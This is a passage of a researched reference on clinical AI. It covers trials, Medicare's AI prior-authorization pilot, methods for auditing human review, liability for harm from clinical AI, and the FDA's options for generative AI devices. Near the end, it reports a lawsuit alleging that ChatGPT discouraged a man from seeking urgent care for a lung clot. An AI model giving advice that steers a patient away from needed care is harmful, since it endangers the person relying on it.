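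This may explain a pattern in trials of language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025) gave 20 clinicians 302 difficult published cases and counted how often a list of up to ten diagnoses included the right one. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) had 70 clinicians work with a system that compared its diagnosis with theirs.

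| Trial | Clinicians with ordinary resources | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |

In all three trials, AI alone scored highest, although in Everett's the gap between AI alone and clinicians with AI could have been due to chance. Goh and colleagues published a second trial in 2025, on treatment decisions. The 92 physicians scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it. With it, they scored about the same as GPT-4 alone and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

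The models in these trials are now far behind the best available, so today's AI would probably score higher on its own. But written cases favor the software because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. A clinician at the bedside may notice something that never reaches the model.

In other studies, people and AI did best together. Steiner and colleagues (2018) had six pathologists look for cancer in 70 lymph-node slides. With an algorithm's help, the pathologists were more accurate than they or the algorithm were alone, and they found 91% of very small tumor deposits, compared with 83% without help. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined separate diagnoses from physicians and language models on 2,133 cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only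 models, because people and models tended to make different mistakes.

Zöller's physicians never saw the models' answers, so the AI could not sway them. In ordinary review, the clinician sees the software's answer first and may adopt its mistakes. To prevent this, clinicians could commit to their own answer before seeing the software's. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found no significant difference, but their AI was usually right, so the trial provides little evidence about whether answering first helps clinicians catch its errors.

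### Keeping the skill to check

A reviewer who always works with AI may lose the ability to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this among 19 highly experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced software to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopy. In the three months before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

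The drop is worrying, but lost skill may not explain all of it. After the software arrived, the detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than the rate before it arrived. Randomized trials have consistently found that AI raises detection, according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, so something else probably changed. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired endoscopists or a different mix of patients could account for part of the fall.

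Training with AI may have the opposite effect on beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better work. That study was small and retrospective. A prospective design, like the one Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, is better suited to separating skill loss from changes in workload. Meanwhile, a hospital can have its staff do some cases without AI and track the results, which would reveal a decline whatever its cause.

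### Medicare's prior-authorization pilot

WISeR began on January 1, 2026, in six states and covers services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. CMS lets private vendors' software approve requests without human review but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every denial. CMS officials did not clarify how thorough that review had to be at a public session in July 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

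The best-known result comes from Texas, where 62% of requests won approval on first submission and 84% after physician review at Cohere Health, the company that handles the state, according to Washington Post reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The AI reportedly approved the 62%, but this wording does not establish that software did so alone. Nonalgorithmic presents the figures alongside government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained by suing CMS, but they did not come from those records. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026) quoted them in March, citing the Post, before EFF released the first records in September.

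Out of 1,000 requests, 620 would get approval at first, 220 more would get it after review, and 160 would not get it at all. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the 380 requests that had not passed at first. This is good evidence that Cohere's reviewers were not simply accepting the first result, and that many patients would have been worse off if that result had been final.

The 58% figure does not show that the AI was wrong that often. Cohere's chief medical officer told Medical Economics, in *'AI is never used to deny care'* (2026), that missing information causes a significant share of denials. If a doctor's office left out a scan and sent it later, the software may have been right to hold the request. Nobody has to review the 620 early approvals, so the figures don't show whether those were correct. They also don't show whether the 160 denials were correct, though results from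 appeals and from discussions between doctors would help with that. In June, Democrats in Congress asked CMS how many decisions such discussions had overturned (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

The released records show how much review can vary under one rule. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Different services and paperwork may explain part of the contrast with Texas. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that in March CMS told Virtix it saw "denial patterns that raise questions". In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS a month before launch that its software was unfinished and it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

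The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a financial reason to deny requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A company gets one payment per patient for a service no matter how often the doctor resubmits a request, covers the cost of handling resubmissions, and loses the payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and cuts payments for poor accuracy. According to EFF, however, a low quality score reduces payment by only 5% to 10%.

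Even a review that reaches the right answer can harm patients if it takes too long. According to EFF, one request went unanswered for 83 days. A report from Senator Cantwell's office describes a patient in Washington State whose request for a spinal injection was first denied and then approved, more than seven weeks after he applied. He had been in too much pain to leave the house. Because the review eventually corrected the mistake, his case would look like a success in a record of final decisions alone.

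### Measuring whether review works

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record which alerts staff overrode, which outputs they reversed, and how long each review took. Most software can log these automatically.

An **override rate**, the share of outputs that reviewers change, means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. If testing shows that a tool errs in 10% of cases and reviewers change only 2% of its outputs, at least 8% of cases still contain an error. A very high override rate may mean that the tool is poor or that staff dismiss it out of habit. Reviewers should also record a reason for each change, since a denial reversed because a missing scan arrived is not evidence about the quality of the software's decisions.

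Time per case can show that a proper review was impossible. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's record. Cigna disputed the account. A hospital could set a minimum by timing careful reviewers on a sample of cases, then investigate anyone who is regularly much faster. But a reviewer could evade this check by leaving a file open without reading it.

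**Planted errors** test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners see. A hospital could mix archived cases with known diagnoses into the normal workload and attach wrong AI outputs to some of them. This would put no patient at risk, because the real treatment decisions have already been made. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, offers a simple scoring rule, under which a reviewer fails if the rating or the recommended treatment matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Hospitals could also test reviewers with faulty explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested doctors this way without telling them the explanations were faulty.

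A few planted errors will not give a reliable result. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, it narrows to 71% to 87%. A department could plant about two errors a week, or 100 a year, which is enough to judge the group but not each member. The hospital should also include correct outputs among the archived cases and count how often reviewers wrongly change them, because staff could otherwise pass by rejecting everything.

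These tests can also show whether reviewers feel free to reject a tool's output. If reviewers catch a planted error in a private test but let similar errors through in daily work, managers should ask whether workload or pressure to agree is the reason. A sensible rule would set a minimum catch rate and bar the hospital from counting human review as a safeguard for that tool until reviewers reach it.

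## Who is liable when clinical AI causes harm

US law has no specific type of claim for injuries involving AI, so an injured patient must rely on existing ones. What she must prove depends on whom she sues.

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness on one side. Software checks her head CT for bleeding and marks it normal. The radiologist agrees, and doctors give her a clot-dissolving drug because they think an artery is blocked. She is bleeding into her brain, the drug makes it worse, and she suffers permanent damage. She could sue the radiologist for malpractice, the hospital for negligence and the software's maker under product liability law.

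Courts have decided few cases about harm from clinical AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, in medicine and elsewhere. The courts did not distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a drug-ordering screen could affect a case about a model that reads scans. Lawsuits over a new technology also take time to appear. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the first suits in Cook County, Illinois, came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

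### The claim against the radiologist

In a malpractice case, the patient must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured her as a result. If a radiologist missed a bleed, other radiologists would testify about whether a careful colleague would have seen it.

AI changes little about this proof, because the radiologist had the whole scan. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a 2023 Alabama case, a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal. His doctors accepted the result, and he died weeks later. The claim against the doctors could go to trial on the allegation that they should have questioned the output or reached the right answer themselves.

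The patient has a harder case when the clinician had nothing to check the AI's output against, as with a risk score built from hundreds of entries in a record. Mello and Guha note that models work better for some groups than others, so it is difficult to prove that a doctor should have known an output was unreliable for a particular patient. If the hospital never tested the tool locally, nobody knew how well it worked for patients like that one.

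### What mock jurors decide

A malpractice verdict depends heavily on how jurors react to the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment close to this case. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed lung abnormality, and the researchers varied what they learned about the AI. These are the results for the bleed:

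| What the jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed | 50% |
| Both missed it, and jurors learned how often the AI's normal results are wrong | 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |

The AI's agreement alone gave the radiologist little protection. With about 260 people in each group, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance.

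The error rate made a larger difference, but lawyers could present it in more than one way. If uAI Easy Triage ICH, which has 92% sensitivity and 95% specificity, reads 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a bleed, it misses 8 bleeds and correctly leaves 855 healthy scans unflagged. Just under 1% of its unflagged scans (8 of 863) therefore contain a bleed. The radiologist's lawyer would probably use that figure to argue that trusting the tool was reasonable. The patient's lawyer would reply that the tool misses about one bleed in 12 and that a careful radiologist would have known this.

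Radiologists fared worst when they overruled an AI that was right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% of jurors in the lung case sided with the patient after such a disagreement. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, worries that doctors will order unnecessary tests to protect themselves. If 2% of scans show a bleed, uAI Easy Triage ICH wrongly flags 49 of every 1,000 scans. A radiologist afraid to overrule it could order a needless follow-up for all 49.

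Radiologists may reduce this penalty by reading the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist still reported none. The share of jurors who found a breach of duty was 75% when the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the flag, and 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Reading the scan first may also limit automation bias, but it takes the radiologist longer.

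Other researchers have studied treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely on court-appointed medical experts instead of a jury. In the scenario, an AI recommends either the standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

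| The doctor's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Rejected that advice | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Accepted advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Rejected that advice | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard AI advice than for accepting it. When the advice was nonstandard, the choice made no clear difference. These results count against some legal scholars' prediction that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI recommendations. But the differences are small, and the researchers excluded almost half of the Americans they recruited for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. Mock jurors in such studies also read only a short text and never hear opposing experts, whose testimony could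 matter more in a real trial than anything about the AI.

### The claim against the hospital

A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, but many radiologists work for separate companies. The patient could instead argue that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, updating or monitoring the software. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that a hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because that software performed administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence, which usually has fewer procedural requirements than malpractice.

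The patient with the bleed would first have to show how a careful hospital tests such tools, but neither federal rules nor the Joint Commission's voluntary guidance sets a clear standard.

Causation is even harder to prove. Suppose the tool's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80% and the hospital had not noticed. Out of every 100 bleeds, the tool now misses 20, including 10 it would have missed anyway. The chance that the decline explains her missed bleed is 50%, and US civil courts generally require more than 50%. She could lose even with perfect records of the decline. She would also have to show that proper monitoring would have detected the decline in time, and detecting it takes about 69 confirmed bleeds.

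Liability can also discourage monitoring, because a hospital that records a decline in an AI tool's performance creates evidence that could be used against it. Many states reduce this risk by keeping some internal quality reviews confidential. Hospitals also have a reason to monitor, since a jury might consider a hospital with no test results careless.

### The claim against the maker

Product liability can make a company pay for harm from a defective product without proof that the company was careless. The doctrine developed around physical goods, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. One court in a nonmedical case dismissed a design claim because it did not consider algorithms products, and it also raised free speech concerns. More recent rulings have favored plaintiffs. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*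 (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a design-defect claim over a chatbot to proceed.

In *Fischman* (2026), a federal court predicted that the Texas Supreme Court would treat an electronic health record system as a product. Hudson (2026), writing on a blog that sides with drug and device makers, objects that the court barely discussed the usual limits on such predictions. The ruling only let the lawsuit continue and did not establish that the company was liable.

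For a **design defect**, most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable. A tool with 92% sensitivity misses 8% of bleeds even when it works as intended, so a miss alone doesn't prove that the design was defective. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs often lose because they point to the software's failure without identifying a specific flaw. This patient could argue for a lower alert threshold, which might have caught her bleed. The maker would answer that a lower threshold would also have produced more false alarms.

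She does have an advantage over someone hurt by a broken machine, because her scan still exists. An expert could run it through the version the hospital used, a later version and a competitor's product. If an alternative available at the time finds the bleed without many more false alarms overall, she has evidence of a safer design. This works only if the maker has kept the old version and a court gives her access to it.

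To win a **failure-to-warn** claim, the plaintiff must prove that the maker knew or should have known about a risk, such as poor results on small bleeds, and did not disclose it. In most states the maker only has to warn the clinician. She must also show that a warning would have changed the outcome. The radiologist might have to testify that he would have looked more carefully, which amounts to admitting that he didn't look carefully enough.

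Problems with a user interface are easier to explain to a court. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, physicians using a drug-management program believed they had scheduled a medication when they had not. The court upheld the claim that the interface was defective.

The lawsuits over the TruDi surgical navigation system show how hard it is to get evidence about a model. One patient asked a Texas court to order a deposition from Acclarent before she sued. She wanted to know who had supplied the AI and why the company had added it, according to Bishop in *AI Litigation Update*. Acclarent offered a written statement about the supplier, but she refused it. The trial court ordered the deposition, but an appeals court sided with Acclarent in June 2024.

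Both stroke patients who sued allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. Reuters reported that one of them, Donna Fernihough, claims Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Jurors might find that number alarming, although the FDA accepted an 80% goal for sensitivity and specificity when it cleared Aidoc's aneurysm tool. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Court orders keep much of the evidence confidential, so the public cannot judge the claims.

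### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Even a strong product liability claim can fail because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The 1976 device law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury's finding that a design was unsafe can count as a state requirement.

Whether federal law blocks a patient's lawsuit depends on the device's route to market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part cleared through the 510(k) route. The FDA had compared the part with an older product and had not required any particular design, so the lawsuit did not conflict with any FDA requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval burst in a patient's artery. The Court blocked the claims because the FDA had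 reviewed that specific device's safety and the maker could not change it without permission. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements and state law provides a matching claim, but that is difficult. Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder* describes a March 2026 decision against the family of an infant whose approved cochlear implant short-circuited.

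Few makers of AI devices have this protection, because about 96% of the devices came through the 510(k) route. Makers of software that falls outside the definition of a device cannot claim it either. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the De Novo route, where a maker could argue that the FDA's special controls are specific enough to block a lawsuit.

The rule limiting lawsuits over approved devices has a sound rationale, because the FDA weighs a device's effects on all patients while jurors see one who was injured. This rationale is weaker for AI, since a model's accuracy can decline after approval. Unless the FDA made monitoring a condition of approval, a patient injured years later might be unable to sue over performance that nobody had rechecked.

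### How contracts move the loss

Contracts often determine who ends up paying. In *Sampson*, the developer's license left final medical decisions to physicians. This was one reason the court dismissed the negligence claim against the developer, even though the patient had never signed the license.

Contracts can also change who pays after a verdict. Suppose a jury awards the patient with the bleed $10 million and assigns 40% of the blame to the maker, 30% to the hospital and 30% to the radiologist. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the maker (cover its losses) for claims arising from clinical use, it pays the maker's $4 million on top of its own $3 million. The maker then pays none of the award and has less reason to fix the model.

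Mello and Guha recommend that developers accept liability for errors in the model's output and that hospitals accept it for poor deployment or misuse. But a missed bleed could count as either if the hospital chose the alert threshold. A clearer contract would make the developer pay whenever sensitivity on the hospital's own patients fell below a stated figure. The hospital should also require the developer to carry insurance, because a bankrupt startup couldn't pay. Mello and Guha describe a buyer's market, with many developers competing for hospital contracts. That may be true of scan-reading tools, but not of record systems.

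### The European rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), removes several of these obstacles. It defines software as a product and does not require proof that the maker was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from December 9.

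A patient with a missed bleed would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but she would have more help:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it. The maker can try to disprove it.
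- The maker is responsible for faulty updates, and for missing updates necessary for safety, while it controls the software.
- A radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes her, and no contract can limit it.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The AI Act's requirements on data and human oversight do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so patients cannot yet rely on them for this presumption.

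The directive leaves open whether one missed bleed makes software defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and nobody can expect software to find every bleed. But courts must also consider whether a product intended to prevent harm failed to do so. Hospitals face a new risk too, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a purchased model could therefore take on the maker's liability.

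The directive covers claims over defective products, not a doctor's or hospital's carelessness. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025, the Commission said there was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. It withdrew the proposal that October. A European patient may therefore find it easier to sue the maker than the hospital, even when the hospital was more at fault.

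### Proposals for changing liability

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants federal and state laws that protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. This safe harbor makes sense if the software relied on incomplete test results that the doctor couldn't see. But in the missed-bleed case, it would remove the patient's simplest claim, against a specialist who had the full scan, and leave her with the claim that requires access to the model. Lawmakers could limit the protection to clinicians who record their own reading before seeing the AI's, or whose department has tested its reviewers with planted errors and shown that they catch mistakes.

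The association also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harm when they require clinicians to use a particular product. This is easier to justify, because an organization that takes away a doctor's choice is also better able than the doctor to test the tool.

Mandatory insurance for AI companies, another of the association's requests, would ensure that money is available but would not make a case easier to prove. A compensation fund could pay patients without a trial. As an invented example, suppose software checks one million head scans a year and 50 patients suffer serious harm from bleeds that both it and the radiologist missed. Paying each patient $1 million would require $50 per scan. Radiologists also miss bleeds without AI, so the fund would have to either investigate each case or pay for ordinary human errors too. A flat fee would also give makers no reason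 to improve their tools. The fund could charge more for tools that miss more bleeds, but it would need reliable performance data from hospitals.

The case for holding makers liable is strongest when software acts without a clinician, since there may be no doctor to sue. Utah set liability terms in advance for its trial of AI prescription renewals, but consumer chatbots have no such terms. According to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026), Scott Winters of Florida sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he also accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license. A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would create federal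 product liability claims for AI, including negligent design and failure to warn. Hudson criticizes the bill for relying on chatbot lawsuits in which no court has yet found anyone liable.

### Can liability replace regulation?

Unlike device law, lawsuits can reach decision support and chatbots that the FDA never reviews, and a court can judge what was reasonable in one hospital without a national threshold. Companies that expect to pay for injuries also have a reason to prevent them.

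But this incentive depends on patients knowing that software contributed to their injury and being able to prove it. If cancer-detection software misses five more cancers a year after a hospital changes its scanners, no patient can show that hers was one of the five. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court, according to Penn State, so other hospitals may never hear about a fault. Jurors also tend to blame the person they can see. Bettelheim describes Johns Hopkins research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Clinicians therefore face the greatest threat of a lawsuit, but they cannot retrain the model.

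Liability works better alongside regulation, which produces much of the evidence that a court needs. Premarket tests show what the maker promised, and required logs can show what the clinician saw. Lawmakers would need to coordinate liability rules with regulation. Once the EU's AI Act applies to medical devices, hospitals will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but an injured patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital could therefore lawfully delete the record of the software's output before the patient files a claim.

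## The FDA's options for generative AI

Most device review assumes a product with a defined purpose and a limited range of outputs. Software that writes free text has neither, and the FDA has not decided how to review it. The agency describes its options in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026.

### Why free text is hard to review

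A tool that flags bleeding on head scans takes one kind of image and either raises an alert or doesn't, so its maker can test it on a few hundred representative scans. Generative AI accepts almost any question and can answer in countless ways. The FDA acknowledges that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

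The same question can also produce different answers. Suppose a system gives a dangerous answer to one question 2% of the time. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a safe answer, and would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous one.

Open-ended use makes a product hard to classify. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the FDA warned its outside advisers that it may struggle to choose a risk class when the intended use is not well defined. The maker's stated purpose may not be enough to classify a product, as the UK's tests of the TORTUS scribe showed.

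The FDA has not cleared a product that answers whatever medical question a user asks, so the maker of such a product would have no predicate. The maker would probably have to file a De Novo request or narrow the product until it resembled something already cleared.

Finally, another company's foundation model is hard for a device maker to evaluate and to keep stable. The FDA noted in 2024 that even the developers of such models typically cannot know everything in their training data, and the device maker knows less.

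### Whether the FDA has authorized any

The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI device. But in June, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, UpDoc said it had the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing large language model, which seems to contradict the department's statement. UpDoc's claim appears to concern an insulin-management app for adults with type 2 diabetes that the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025.

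The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software to which patients report their glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. A clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting it, and the software computes each instruction from those settings. The summary does not mention a language model. In 2024 the FDA defined a generative AI device as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and it may not count a conversational front end as one.

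Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) suggests that the main risk in such a design is passing on the wrong facts from the conversation. If the app records a glucose reading of 130 as 180, it will calculate a dose correctly from the wrong number. The FDA's summary covers usability tests but includes no clinical study and no error rate for the conversation.

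Other products would generate medical content themselves. Aidoc's First Read drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to approve, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. A breakthrough designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but it does not allow the company to sell the product. A pilot called TEMPO, however, exempts companies from premarket authorization while they collect data from actual use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Patients can therefore use some generative AI for treatment before the FDA has reviewed it.

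### The status of the paper

The discussion paper mostly describes possible methods and includes 26 questions for the public. It is neither guidance nor a proposal. The FDA says the paper does not communicate even proposed expectations for future applications, or address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

Formal policy could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to its main guidance documents only years later. Until then, companies will have to infer the agency's views from its decisions on individual products.

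### The two risk axes

The FDA would place each function of a device on two axes. The first is what the function does, and it has four levels: giving non-directive information, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second is how much a wrong output could harm someone, from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples of how risk varies. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

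The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive, and a conversation that begins with general information can end with an instruction. The same tool may rank as riskier for patients than for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot an error.

Here is how three products might fit. The placements are this reference's own, because the FDA has not published any for them.

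| Product | What the function does | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| First Read, drafting an X-ray report | Gives information to a radiologist, and directs action if the draft recommends a further scan | Severe if the draft omits a collapsed lung and the radiologist approves it |
| UpDoc, telling a patient how much insulin to take | Directs action | Severe, because too much insulin can cause a coma |
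| Limbic, guiding a therapy exercise by phone | Directs action, increasingly so as a conversation develops | Limited in most calls, severe if the caller is suicidal and the agent misses it |

All three products can cause severe harm, so the second axis hardly separates them. It is more useful to distinguish them by who might catch a mistake. A radiologist can check a draft against the image, but a patient alone at home has only the app's instruction.

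The axes also leave out how often the software is wrong. UpDoc's fixed dosing rules should make a wrong dose much less likely than if a language model chose the number, but both designs would fall in the same place on the grid. That is acceptable if the grid only determines how much evidence a maker needs, because the evidence should then show the error rate. The FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, as Covington points out.

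### Testing competence

The FDA would evaluate the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not the foundation model alone. This competency-based approach borrows from how doctors train and qualify, an idea that others have extended to licensing AI. The evaluation would have two stages.

The first option is **benchmarking**, in which the maker runs the device through large sets of test cases. The FDA lists ten elements, including whether the device recognizes emergencies, stays within its purpose, indicates uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and gives consistent answers when a question is rephrased. The maker would set the scoring rules in advance. Independent experts would judge the answers, and one of them could be a language model if it were independent of the device's maker and the developer of the device's underlying model.

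The second is **clinical confirmation**, for which the FDA describes five methods:

- running the device on stored data from real patients;
- shadow deployment, in which it runs during normal care but nobody acts on its output;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases;
- a prospective study, which might be a randomized trial.

Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, but not every device would need a prospective study.

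Many medical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. The choice of comparison matters because a tool as good as the median clinician would help someone who otherwise could not see a doctor, but could leave someone worse off if it kept them from seeing a specialist.

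A maker can't determine from either comparison how many errors are too many. Lenz, who advises device makers, criticizes the FDA for not explaining how makers should derive their acceptance criteria, and argues that this question should come before risk and testing methods. Suppose 100,000 people ask a symptom checker for advice and 2,000 of them have an emergency. A tool that sends 97% of the people with emergencies to hospital and wrongly sends 10% of everyone else misses 60 emergencies and causes 9,800 unnecessary visits. A more cautious setting might miss 20 emergencies and cause 19,600 unnecessary visits. The FDA counts both kinds of error as harm but offers no way to weigh one against the other.

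### Whether benchmark scores predict safe use

The best evidence that they may not comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In this randomized experiment, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and tried to name a likely condition and decide where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home.

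| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. They often gave the model incomplete information or failed to pick out the right suggestion from its answer. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions, but a benchmark that supplies all the relevant facts would not show whether they do. In a 2024 trial, doctors using GPT-4 also scored far below GPT-4 alone.

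High scores can also reflect familiarity with a test's format. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues took 68 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". Six models' accuracy fell by 9 to 38 percentage points. The two models designed for step-by-step reasoning lost the least, so the weakness may be shrinking. The FDA recognizes related problems with public benchmarks, including test questions that have leaked into a model's training data.

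A capable model can still improve care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a language model checked some clinicians' decisions. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the model. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they felt afterwards. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study.

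The FDA acknowledges that benchmarking may not fully establish how a device will perform in clinical use, so it adds clinical confirmation. But its cheaper confirmation methods have the same weakness for consumer tools. Stored cases and shadow deployment leave out how users respond to the output, and trained actors may describe symptoms more clearly than frightened patients do. A tool that gives patients urgent advice should therefore be tested with ordinary users before sale, whatever its benchmark scores.

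### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

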